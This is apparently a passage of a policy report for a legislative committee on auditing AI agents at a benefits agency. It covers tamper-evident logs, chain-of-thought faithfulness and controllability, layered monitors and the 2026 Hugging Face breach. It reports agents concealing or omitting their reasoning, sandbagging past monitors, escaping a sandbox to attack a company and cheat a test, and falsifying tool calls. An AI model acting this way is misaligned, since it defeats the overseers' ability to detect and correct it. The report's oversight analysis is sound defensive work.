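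| Model company's bill | Logged model calls and their length | Unlogged use of the model | Models from another company or on the agency's own computers |
| Network provider's records | Logged calls to outside services | Connections with no log entry | The content of encrypted traffic, and actions inside one computer |

The office should match individual items rather than just totals, because totals can agree by chance or because someone made them agree. For example, the treasury and the log might both list 31,206 payments for Tuesday even though the log omits a real payment and includes an invented one. Matching the reference, amount and date of each payment would expose both errors.

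Some mismatches will be innocent. The treasury may book a payment made at 23:59 under the following day, and a model call that the software retried may appear twice on the bill. The office could give the agency a few days to explain each mismatch and then investigate those still unexplained. The office should also get the lists directly from the treasury and the companies, since the agency could edit any lists it forwards.

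### False entries

A hash chain would have preserved the agent's closing note, "Tenancy confirmed", word for word. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious source can insert garbage into their log, and Brömme points out that a compromised recording system could suppress a real message and hash a harmless one in its place. If an attacker gains full control of the recorder's computer, *Agent Flight Recorder* protects only the entries made before the takeover.

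The recorder can reduce the problem by copying each tool's reply directly instead of relying on the agent's account. Having the tools sign their replies would be better still. If the landlord register signed its "no match" reply, the agency could not change it to "match", even before the software computed the first hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a similar signature for human approvals, binding the approver to one action.

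Matching against outside records also tests whether entries are true. The treasury's list would confirm that 140 left the account, but it would not settle whether the tenancy was genuine. The register might be out of date, in which case a signed reply would be authentic but wrong.

### Which model ran

The requested and reported model names in the record are only claims, and hashing them does not make them more reliable. Hardware attestation could provide better evidence. A special processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. An outside party checks the signature and compares the hash with one published by the software's developer.

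*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests adding attestation to the gateway in future work. The committee could then verify that the agency was running the published recording software, instead of taking the agency's word that nobody had disabled part of it. The remaining risks would be theft of the signing key and activity outside the part of the system that the chip measures. Another 2026 draft on auditing agents, also circulated through the IETF, makes attestation optional.

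In principle, the same method could cover the model, because a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are a file that a chip can hash. This would require a lot from the model company, which would have to use suitable hardware, publish a hash for every version, and sign each answer with a key tied to the attested computer. Without those signatures, somebody could show a valid attestation for one model while the answers came from another.

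The hash is also of little use unless independent evaluators tested the same file. Even then, it would identify the model without showing that the model handles missing tenancies sensibly. Until companies offer all this, the agency probably has to rely on contract terms and the provider's bills. It could also run the same test claims every day and look for sudden changes in the answers. This might reveal that the model had been swapped, but it could not prove which model was running.

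### "Immutable" and blockchain logs

Some products are sold as logs that nobody can change. Write-once storage is one example, but Crosby and Wallach object that its security depends on the device working correctly. It also depends on the agency not swapping the device for one that holds a different log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format with a hash chain and optional signatures. This would expose a clumsy edit, but an agency that held the whole log and the signing key could rebuild and re-sign it, so the format would still need an outside witness.

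A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers store, so no single party can easily rewrite it. *Agent Flight Recorder* and Brömme would both put only hashes on it, so the records themselves stay elsewhere and somebody can still delete them. The ledger serves as a witness, and with roots on a blockchain, *Agent Flight Recorder* detected every forked history in its test.

According to Brömme, a hash on a blockchain shows only that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time. It does not show that the record is true, that the recorder captured it honestly, that no other records are missing, or which model produced an answer. The order of entries on the ledger may also reflect fees and network delays instead of the order in which the agents acted, so the gateway's sequence numbers are still necessary.

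The cost depends heavily on the ledger. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates that recording one root for every hundred events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network that settles its transactions there in batches. For the agency's 700,000 daily records, that would be about $48,000 a day on the main blockchain or $16 a day on the other network. These estimates assume fixed fees and a price of $2,500 for ether, Ethereum's currency.

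Even at $16 a day, a blockchain would add little here. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes one as justified mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral record keeper, and the committee can use the legislature's audit office as the keeper. A blockchain would make more sense if the agency's agents handed work to those of a foreign benefits agency and neither government accepted the other's record keeper.

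## Judging how far reasoning logs can be believed

A tamper-evident log would preserve the tenant's reasoning text exactly as the model produced it, including the line "Treat as confirmed", but it could not show that this line explains the payment. The agent may have skipped the check because the case had to close that day, as the text suggests, or it may have been going to pay even without the deadline and only produced a plausible reason. The committee needs to know which is true before it blames the manager who set the deadline.

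### Faithfulness, monitorability and controllability

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what actually drove the agent's action. Investigators can test this by changing one detail of a case and running it again. Suppose they rerun the tenant's case on a copy of the agency's systems, 200 times for each version. The agent pays without confirmation in 90 runs with the same-day deadline and in 88 runs without it. When they keep the deadline but remove an old case note that reads "reliable claimant, no concerns", it pays without confirmation in only 12. The note therefore had a large effect on the agent's decision, while the deadline had almost none. Because the reasoning text mentions the deadline but never the note, it is unfaithful.

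A monitor could still catch the payment from that text, because "Treat as confirmed" shows that the agent paid on an unconfirmed tenancy, whatever the cause. Monitorability only requires that the evidence expose the misconduct, so an overseer looking for improper payments can use unfaithful logs. The committee needs faithfulness later, when it wants to fix the cause or hold somebody responsible. If it trusted the log's explanation here, it would abolish the deadline and the improper payments would continue.

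*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) proposes three kinds of test for this property. Some resemble the reruns above: researchers add a hint to a task, and a monitor has to judge from the agent's reasoning whether the hint changed the answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps the agent took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the result has a property that researchers can check separately, such as a program that cheats on its tests. The score combines two rates:

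`score = (share of true cases detected) × (share of other cases correctly cleared)`

A monitor that detects 80% of the true cases and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

A faithful reasoning log can also be useless, for example if it is in shorthand that only the model understands. UK AISI looked for this in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute could generally follow Astra's reasoning but found it more compressed and more often unclearly phrased than that of earlier models.

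Controllability is a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on request while still doing the task. A highly controllable agent could process the tenant's claim and, if told to, leave every mention of the register out of its reasoning. That isn't misconduct, and a model might never use the ability unprompted. But a harmless-looking log is weaker evidence of harmless conduct when the model has this ability, because a model that cannot control its reasoning text even when asked probably cannot clean it up to deceive a monitor either.

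### Why the text reveals anything

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If a problem needs more steps than that allows, the model has to store intermediate results. It can do this by writing them down, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one.

A current model can work out the tenant's arrears of 140 without writing anything. If the arrears covered fourteen months, with three rent changes and two part-months, the model might be unable to work them out without writing down the sums, and a monitor would then see them.

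OpenAI tested whether models can hide reasoning that they need. It gave them programming work along with a hard maths problem to solve secretly. The maths problems it chose took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra work every time. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost completely at some problems that it could solve well when they were its main task. OpenAI concluded that Astra is unlikely to be able to hide complex misconduct that requires long written reasoning.

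A benefits agency's worst failures may not require an AI agent to write out any reasoning. An agent can easily decide to treat a missing tenancy as confirmed without doing so. The tenant's agent wrote that decision down out of a habit it acquired in training, and another model might have paid the claim without recording why. Because agents need to write out their reasoning only for harder tasks, the logs protect the committee well against an elaborate fraud but poorly against a skipped check, which is probably the more common problem.

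*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. It also finds that an operator can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar performance from a more monitorable agent. The smaller model costs more to run this way because it produces many more tokens. For runs that move money, the agency may well find the extra cost worthwhile.

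### What makes the text less revealing

Training can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning without improving what it does. Suppose the agency's supplier finds "Treat as confirmed" in thousands of logs and retrains the model with a penalty whenever such a phrase appears. The model can avoid the penalty either by confirming tenancies properly or by paying as before and leaving the phrase out. A penalty that depends only on the text treats both the same, and leaving out a phrase is likely to be easier to learn. The agency would see fewer suspicious logs and might believe it had solved the problem.

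For this reason, the agency should not let its supplier use the committee's flags on reasoning text to train agents. It can still train them on their actions, for instance by penalising any payment that has no match in the register.

But avoiding such penalties is not enough to keep controllability low. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning, yet controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the model. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase controllability. *Monitoring Monitorability* had found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning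 at the largest scale then available. Both findings may be right, since controllability is only a proxy for monitorability and the newer work covers newer models.

The other cause of decline is that models need fewer written steps. UK AISI measures this with maths-competition problems that a model must answer without written working. It rates each problem's difficulty by how long a strong student would take, then finds the level at which the model succeeds half the time. In the institute's early tests of Astra, that level was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its December 2026 report gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models it had tested before, according to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

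The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes was much larger than the earlier trend would suggest. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can do without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. At that rate, an 8.6-fold increase, or about three doublings, should have taken about three years. The 30.9-minute estimate may be too high, though. UK AISI had little time for the tests, and it warns that Astra could have met some of the problems in training. Skill at competition maths may also be a poor guide to how much an agent can plan silently while handling a housing claim.

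Both tendencies seem likely to continue. OpenAI found that models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps as their basic ability to predict text improves, and some changes in model design have the same effect. OpenAI expects that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. If so, the agency can't assume that next year's model will produce logs as informative as this year's.

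### How far models can control what they write

Researchers at OpenAI and several universities published the main test of controllability, CoT-Control, in March 2026. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning texts in which the model follows the instruction.

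The researchers tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others. Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, with DeepSeek R1 the lowest, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. This was reassuring at the time, because models that fail more than four times in five to follow a simple style rule are unlikely to be able to edit their reasoning to mislead a monitor.

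OpenAI ran part of the same test on Astra six months later. Longer texts are harder to control, so it compared models on texts of similar length. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. These figures cover only question-answering tasks and one range of lengths, so they are not directly comparable with March's 0.1% to 15.4%. The comparison among the three models is fair, and the increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction.

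In one of its examples, OpenAI asked each model a factual question about a government official and told it to think about anything else in its reasoning text. The two older models wrote about the instruction and then about the likely answer. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Someone reading only that text could not have guessed the question, let alone how Astra reached the answer.

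UK AISI found the same trend in its own test, where Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI's December report found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and the report has no figures on how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

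### Whether the ability changes what a monitor sees

An agent at the benefits agency would normally have no instruction to hide anything, so the more relevant results for the committee come from tests in which nobody asks Astra to evade a monitor. OpenAI ran such tests, taken from *Monitoring Monitorability*, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor could read only the reasoning, Astra scored lower on monitorability than Sol at most lengths of text.

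Most of the gap arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to leave out what the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length.

The gap did not close in two tests, which are closer to the tenant's case. In one, the researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning text gave an independent-looking justification, just as the agent's text cited a deadline when the case note had made the difference. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which an investigator who read only the reasoning would have missed.

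Astra's wording also made some misconduct harder to recognise. In programming tasks with no honest solution, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. Whether or not the wording is deliberate, a monitor would have trouble with it, much as "verification handled" is harder to flag than "register check skipped". *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

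Tests in which researchers encouraged evasion gave worse results. When OpenAI merely told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote substantially less, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks on a decoy system. When OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading the reasoning caught Astra in fewer than 11% of cases and Sol in nearly all. The second result matters to anyone who tests agents before buying them, because a deliberately poor answer looks like an honest mistake unless the reasoning reveals the intent.

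OpenAI found Astra more likely than its predecessor, Sol, to respect security and safety restrictions, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which Astra was asked to evade. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Astra behaves worse than Sol, but the committee would be less able to check Astra's good record by reading its reasoning.

Other evidence agrees with OpenAI's. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网科技. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

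The committee knows about these declines partly because companies chose to publish them. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The agency should ask every supplier for these figures before it signs a contract, and again whenever the model changes.

### Does unmonitorable AI undermine accountability?

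In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny. They open with several incidents from 2026, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department.

For the benefits agency, a strong version of this claim would need three premises: accountability depends on knowing why an agent acted, reasoning text is the only good evidence of its reasons, and this evidence is getting worse.

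Accountability does not always depend on knowing why the agent acted. The committee can use the audit trail alone to hold the agency to account for the improper payment of 140. The reason matters more when the committee has to divide responsibility among the manager who wrote the instruction, the company that supplied the model and the officials who approved its use. It also matters if a claimant alleges that the agent refused her because of her nationality, since such a refusal could leave the same audit trail as a refusal for a missing document.

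Investigators could also look for a cause outside the reasoning text by rerunning her case with a different nationality and comparing the results. They would learn more from this than from a log that didn't mention nationality. But reruns need the same version of the model and the full context of the original run, which the agency may not have kept. They also show what changes an agent's behaviour on average, which may not establish what happened in one unusual run. Good reasoning text can at least help investigators choose which details to vary first.

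The evidence that reasoning text is getting worse is fairly strong for Astra, with the reservations already given. There is less evidence for most other models because few developers have published comparable results.

The claim therefore seems right in a narrower form. If agents' reasoning were harder to read, the agency would probably still be answerable for what they did, but it would be harder to establish why they did it and who should have prevented it. An agency with something to hide could even benefit from choosing a model that writes little. A legislature could remove that incentive by requiring the agency to justify a disputed decision with other evidence whenever it cannot produce usable reasoning text, so that the tenant or the refused claimant would not lose her case because the agent wrote nothing down.

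### How much imperfect logs still catch

Reasoning text can greatly improve detection even when it is imperfect. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested monitors on agents that were secretly carrying out a side task. When monitors could read GPT-5's reasoning, the share of side tasks they caught rose by more than 50 percentage points.

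The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much smaller. METR suggests this may be because it had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because monitors already caught the model very often without seeing any reasoning. If the summaries explain the small gain, an agency that receives only summaries from its supplier is losing much of the benefit, but if the high starting rate explains it, the agency is losing very little. The agency can find out by planting known misconduct in test runs and comparing detection rates with full reasoning, summaries and no reasoning.

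Agents also write down things that a careful wrongdoer would leave out. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, yet their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR found no evidence that any of these agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. In a personal comment on UK AISI's May 2026 report, Taylor wrote that AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, for example because a monitor reads their reasoning or they admit it. He added that researchers may be "playing on easy-mode today" compared with what more capable models will require.

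UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

A large number of runs also makes it easier for the committee to detect a fault. Suppose a fault causes 50 improper payments a day, and the reasoning text reveals it in only one run in ten. The chance that at least one of the 50 logs reveals it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Once the overseer has found one such log, investigators can search the audit trails for the other improper payments.

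That calculation assumes that each log has an independent chance of exposing the fault. This is reasonable if the agent only sometimes mentions a skipped check. The assumption fails if training has taught the model never to mention skipped checks, because all 50 runs use the same model and all 50 logs would omit them. A single serious act also has only a 10% chance of being exposed, because it happens in only one run. Imperfect logs are therefore good for revealing common, careless faults, but much less dependable for detecting consistent concealment or a rare catastrophe.

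Counts of misconduct need similar care. In July 2026, UK AISI published a study that used a monitor to find models' attempts to cheat in its evaluations. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had identified. UK AISI still treats its counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. In one case, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert, which is evidence that does not depend on what the model wrote about itself.

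The committee could apply the same reasoning to its own figures. If the overseer confirms 60 improper payments but misses a quarter of the known examples in tests, the true number is probably nearer 80 (60 divided by 0.75). It could be higher, because the examples people find for such tests are likely to be the more obvious ones.

### A rule of evidence

A suspicious log and a clean log deserve different weight, and the difference grows as models write less. Suppose that 5% of runs involve a skipped check, and that 2% of harmless runs contain reasoning that looks suspicious. If the text exposes the fault in 80% of the bad runs, the chance that a run with a clean log is bad is:

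`(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.011`

The table compares this with a model whose text exposes the fault in only 10% of bad runs.

| Bad runs that the text exposes | Chance that a run with suspicious text is bad | Chance that a run with clean text is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 21% | 4.6% |

A clean log cuts the chance of a fault from 5% to about 1% with the more revealing model, but only to 4.6% with the less revealing one, so the committee learns almost nothing from a clean log in the second case. A suspicious log raises the chance at least fourfold with either model, to 68% at most. That is still too low for a finding against anyone, so the overseer would have to check the audit trail before it reported an improper payment.

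Given these figures, the committee could treat a suspicious passage in a reasoning log as enough to open an investigation and decide where to look. The passage could support a finding about what an agent did if the audit trail or an outside record agrees. To support a finding about why the agent did it, there should be separate evidence of the cause, such as reruns in which the behaviour changes when investigators remove the supposed reason. Under this rule, the tenant's log could support a finding about what happened, because the failed query and the payment are both in the audit trail, but not about why, because removing the deadline changed almost nothing.

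Finding nothing suspicious in a reasoning log does not prove that nothing went wrong in the run. It is some evidence if the task was hard, the text is long and complete, and the same version of the model has revealed most planted faults in recent tests. It is very weak evidence if the task was easy or the text is short, and no evidence if there is no text. OpenAI reports that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing when UK AISI tested it on long simulated cyber tasks, so a large agency could have thousands of runs a day with no reasoning text, even if nobody had hidden anything.

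The overseer should count runs without usable reasoning text separately from runs in which it read the text and found nothing suspicious. If 30,000 of a day's 100,000 runs left no usable reasoning text, "no suspicious reasoning found" applies to at most the other 70,000.

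## Building the monitor and setting its alarm threshold

The overseer has to search 100,000 runs a day for the few that a person should read. Some runs leave no usable reasoning text, and reading all the others carefully would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore build monitors in layers, with cheap checks on every run and more thorough checks on fewer runs at each later layer.

### From fixed rules to a human reader

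Fixed rules cost the least. A rule such as "flag any payment in a run whose latest register query did not return a match" takes only a few lines of ordinary software. It would have flagged the tenant's payment of 140 even if the reasoning log had been empty. But if the agent had looked up a neighbouring flat by mistake and got a match, the rule would not have flagged the payment.

Probes look inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that has learned which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany misconduct. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

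`score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ`

The monitor flags the run if the score passes a threshold. A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations, and it can run even when the model writes nothing down. But the probe's weights come from labelled examples, so it may miss misconduct that doesn't resemble them. The agency would also need the model company's help, since a customer who rents a model normally cannot see its activations.

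Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run probes first and pass suspicious cases to a language model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). They designed these systems to catch people misusing a model, which is a different problem from an agent misbehaving on its own.

OpenAI does use probes for the second problem. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system of probes, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, with human responders at the end. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if this causes false alarms. It also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI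 does this because it is still working out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

The reviewer is a language model instructed to look for misconduct in another model's work. OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. In the tenant's run, a reviewer would see the register's "no match", the line "Treat as confirmed" and then the payment. It could notice the inconsistency even if nobody had written a rule about registers. An earlier version of OpenAI's system used GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer and covered tens of millions of interactions, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

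The timing of the review matters when agents work for hours. OpenAI skips the probes and sends everything to the reviewer for its most advanced training runs and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

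For each run the reviewer flags, an investigating agent then reads the whole transcript, including parts that no longer fit in the agent's context, and reconstructs the order of events. OpenAI's version can look up what a task was for and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. Diario TI reports that, for sensitive work, a further automated step compares the transcript with network records and other data before alerting a person. The benefits agency could similarly compare transcripts with the treasury's payment list to catch a falsified one that the earlier layers missed.

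A human reads whatever is left. In the tenant's case, an officer would have to decide whether paying on an unlisted tenancy was a serious violation or a tolerable response to a register known to be slow. Srikumar and Nguyen make a similar point about banks, where the reviewer has to know the subject as well as how to sort alerts.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

A monitor can check an action before it takes effect or review the run later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures. The agency would probably want both, with different settings.

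Blocking could have stopped the payment of 140, whereas a later review could only lead to a request for the money back. But a blocking monitor can use only the record of the run so far. That record would have included the failed register query but not the false closing note, which the agent wrote afterwards. The monitor also has to work quickly, and every false alarm delays a legitimate action. If it wrongly stopped 1% of the agency's runs, about 1,000 claimants a day would wait for money they were owed.

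A later review can draw on the complete run and take more time. Its false alarms use up staff time but don't delay anyone's rent. However, the agent can do damage before the review happens.

Whether the agency blocks an action or reviews it afterwards should depend mainly on whether it can undo the action. It can correct a wrong award next month, but it cannot recall a claimant's medical file from a stranger's inbox. The agency could block disclosures and large payments, and review address changes afterwards. It could also hold ordinary payments for an hour, which would matter little to most tenants and would give the reviewer time to read the finished run before the money goes out.

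OpenAI offers a check in Codex called auto-review, in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. Auto-review was not switched on when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a preliminary test of auto-review on recorded runs from the attack. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

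### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 10 of the agency's 100,000 daily runs are serious violations, and that the reviewer model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. It would raise 9 true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, because almost all runs are harmless. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be genuine. At half an hour each, the flags would take about 504 hours a day to read, or the full working time of 63 people.

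Now suppose the investigating agent checks every flag before a person sees it, and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones.

| Runs left to read | Serious violations | Harmless runs | Reading time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 99,990 | 50,000 hours |
| Flagged by the reviewer | 9 | about 1,000 | about 504 hours |
| Kept by the investigator | about 8 | about 20 | about 14 hours |

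Two people can do 14 hours of reading in a day, and more than a quarter of what they read now consists of genuine violations. But the system misses about two of the ten violations each day, or roughly 700 a year.

The same result follows from odds. Before any check, the odds that a run is a serious violation are about 1 to 10,000. A flag multiplies these odds by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate:

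`(1 / 10,000) × (0.90 / 0.01) × (0.90 / 0.02) ≈ 0.4`

Odds of 0.4 to 1 are a probability of about 29%. The reviewer's false alarm rate deserves so much attention because cutting it from 1% to 0.1% would improve the odds tenfold, while raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would improve them by only a tenth.

Most monitors give each run a score, and the agency chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless runs, so an agency usually cannot catch more violations and reduce false alarms at once with the same monitor. The table gives three invented settings for the reviewer, all with the same investigator behind it.

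| Reviewer's threshold | Violations it catches | False alarm rate | Violations that reach a person | False alarms that reach a person | Daily reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 5.4 | 2 | 3.7 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 8.1 | 20 | 14 hours |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 8.9 | 100 | 54 hours |

Moving from the high to the middle threshold adds about four hours of reading for each additional violation found, and moving from the middle to the low one adds about 50. The committee can choose a threshold if it knows how much harm a violation typically does. Fifty hours would be far too long to spend finding a wrong payment of 140, but reasonable for finding a disclosure of a domestic violence victim's address. The agency could therefore use a low threshold for runs that touch protected addresses and a higher one elsewhere.

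Real misconduct can be rarer than in this example. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one incident per 35,000 transcripts. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would have raised about 1,400 false alarms on those transcripts.

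### When both layers make the same mistake

The figure of 20 false alarms depends on the investigator clearing 98% of the harmless runs that reach it. If the agency measured that rate on ordinary harmless runs, it may be too high. The investigator receives only the 1,000 that the reviewer flagged, perhaps because the landlord's name was misspelt or the claimant had moved three times in a year. If the investigator uses a similar model and reads the same text, these features may mislead it too. If it clears only half of the 1,000, 500 false alarms reach the staff each day, and the reading time rises from 14 hours to about 254.

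Shared mistakes also make a second monitor less useful when the agency adds one as a safety net. Suppose there are ten violations a day, two monitors each read every run and miss 10% of violations, and a flag from either is enough. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of violations (0.1 × 0.1), or about one every ten days. But if they miss the same runs, the second monitor catches nothing that the first doesn't, and about one violation a day gets past both.

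A monitor with a 90% detection rate can still miss one kind of misconduct entirely, because the rate is an average across all kinds. It might catch every improper payment but no improper disclosures. If a software update then causes ten improper disclosures in one day, the monitor will miss all of them, and so will a second monitor with the same gap.

Models can share errors, so adding another kind of evidence is more useful than adding another model. For example, a fixed rule that compares payments with the register does not depend on how convincingly the agent writes. The agency should also test the investigator on runs the reviewer has flagged, because those are the runs the investigator will judge.

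### What the records showed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents weren't allowed to use the internet, but many of them reached it anyway, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for ways to cheat on the test. The incident left an enormous number of records, and people at OpenAI had seen some of the warning signs weeks before.

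| Date (2026) | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to a shared service | OpenAI repaired the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
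| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day and stopped the tests |

These dates come from OpenAI's report, in which the company acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the UN's scientific panel on AI reached a similar view of the events in May, when engineers saw unauthorised traffic but did not understand what it meant until a July audit.

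OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but Diario TI reports that they were not running on these tests. No alarm threshold would have closed that gap in coverage. The alert of 27 June was a different failure. The tool worked, and the people who investigated identified the right test, but they treated the finding as not requiring a stop. Staff get used to dismissing alarms when most are false or minor, so an agency needs to decide in advance what staff must do about a serious one.

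OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. The most severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The benefits agency could apply the same rule to a single agent or type of payment, since applying it to the whole agency would stop everyone's housing benefit over one unexplained flag.

The records also showed that agents were much more likely to look for another way when they could not finish a task properly. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. The tenant's agent also went wrong when it found no match in the register but still had to close the case. The agency could therefore send every run with a failed check or an impossible deadline straight to the reviewer,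 regardless of the probe results.

### How investigators reconstructed it

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

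They established that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. To test whether their transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, most transcripts were missing small pieces.

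At least 96 of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. These were all small tests that were easy to spot, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither report establishes whether they did. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

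Their account has another weakness that any automated overseer would share. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. They spot-checked what they could and had to rely on it for much of the rest. Even so, they thought nobody could have done a comparable investigation in six days without such help.

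### OpenAI's replay and a real alarm in September

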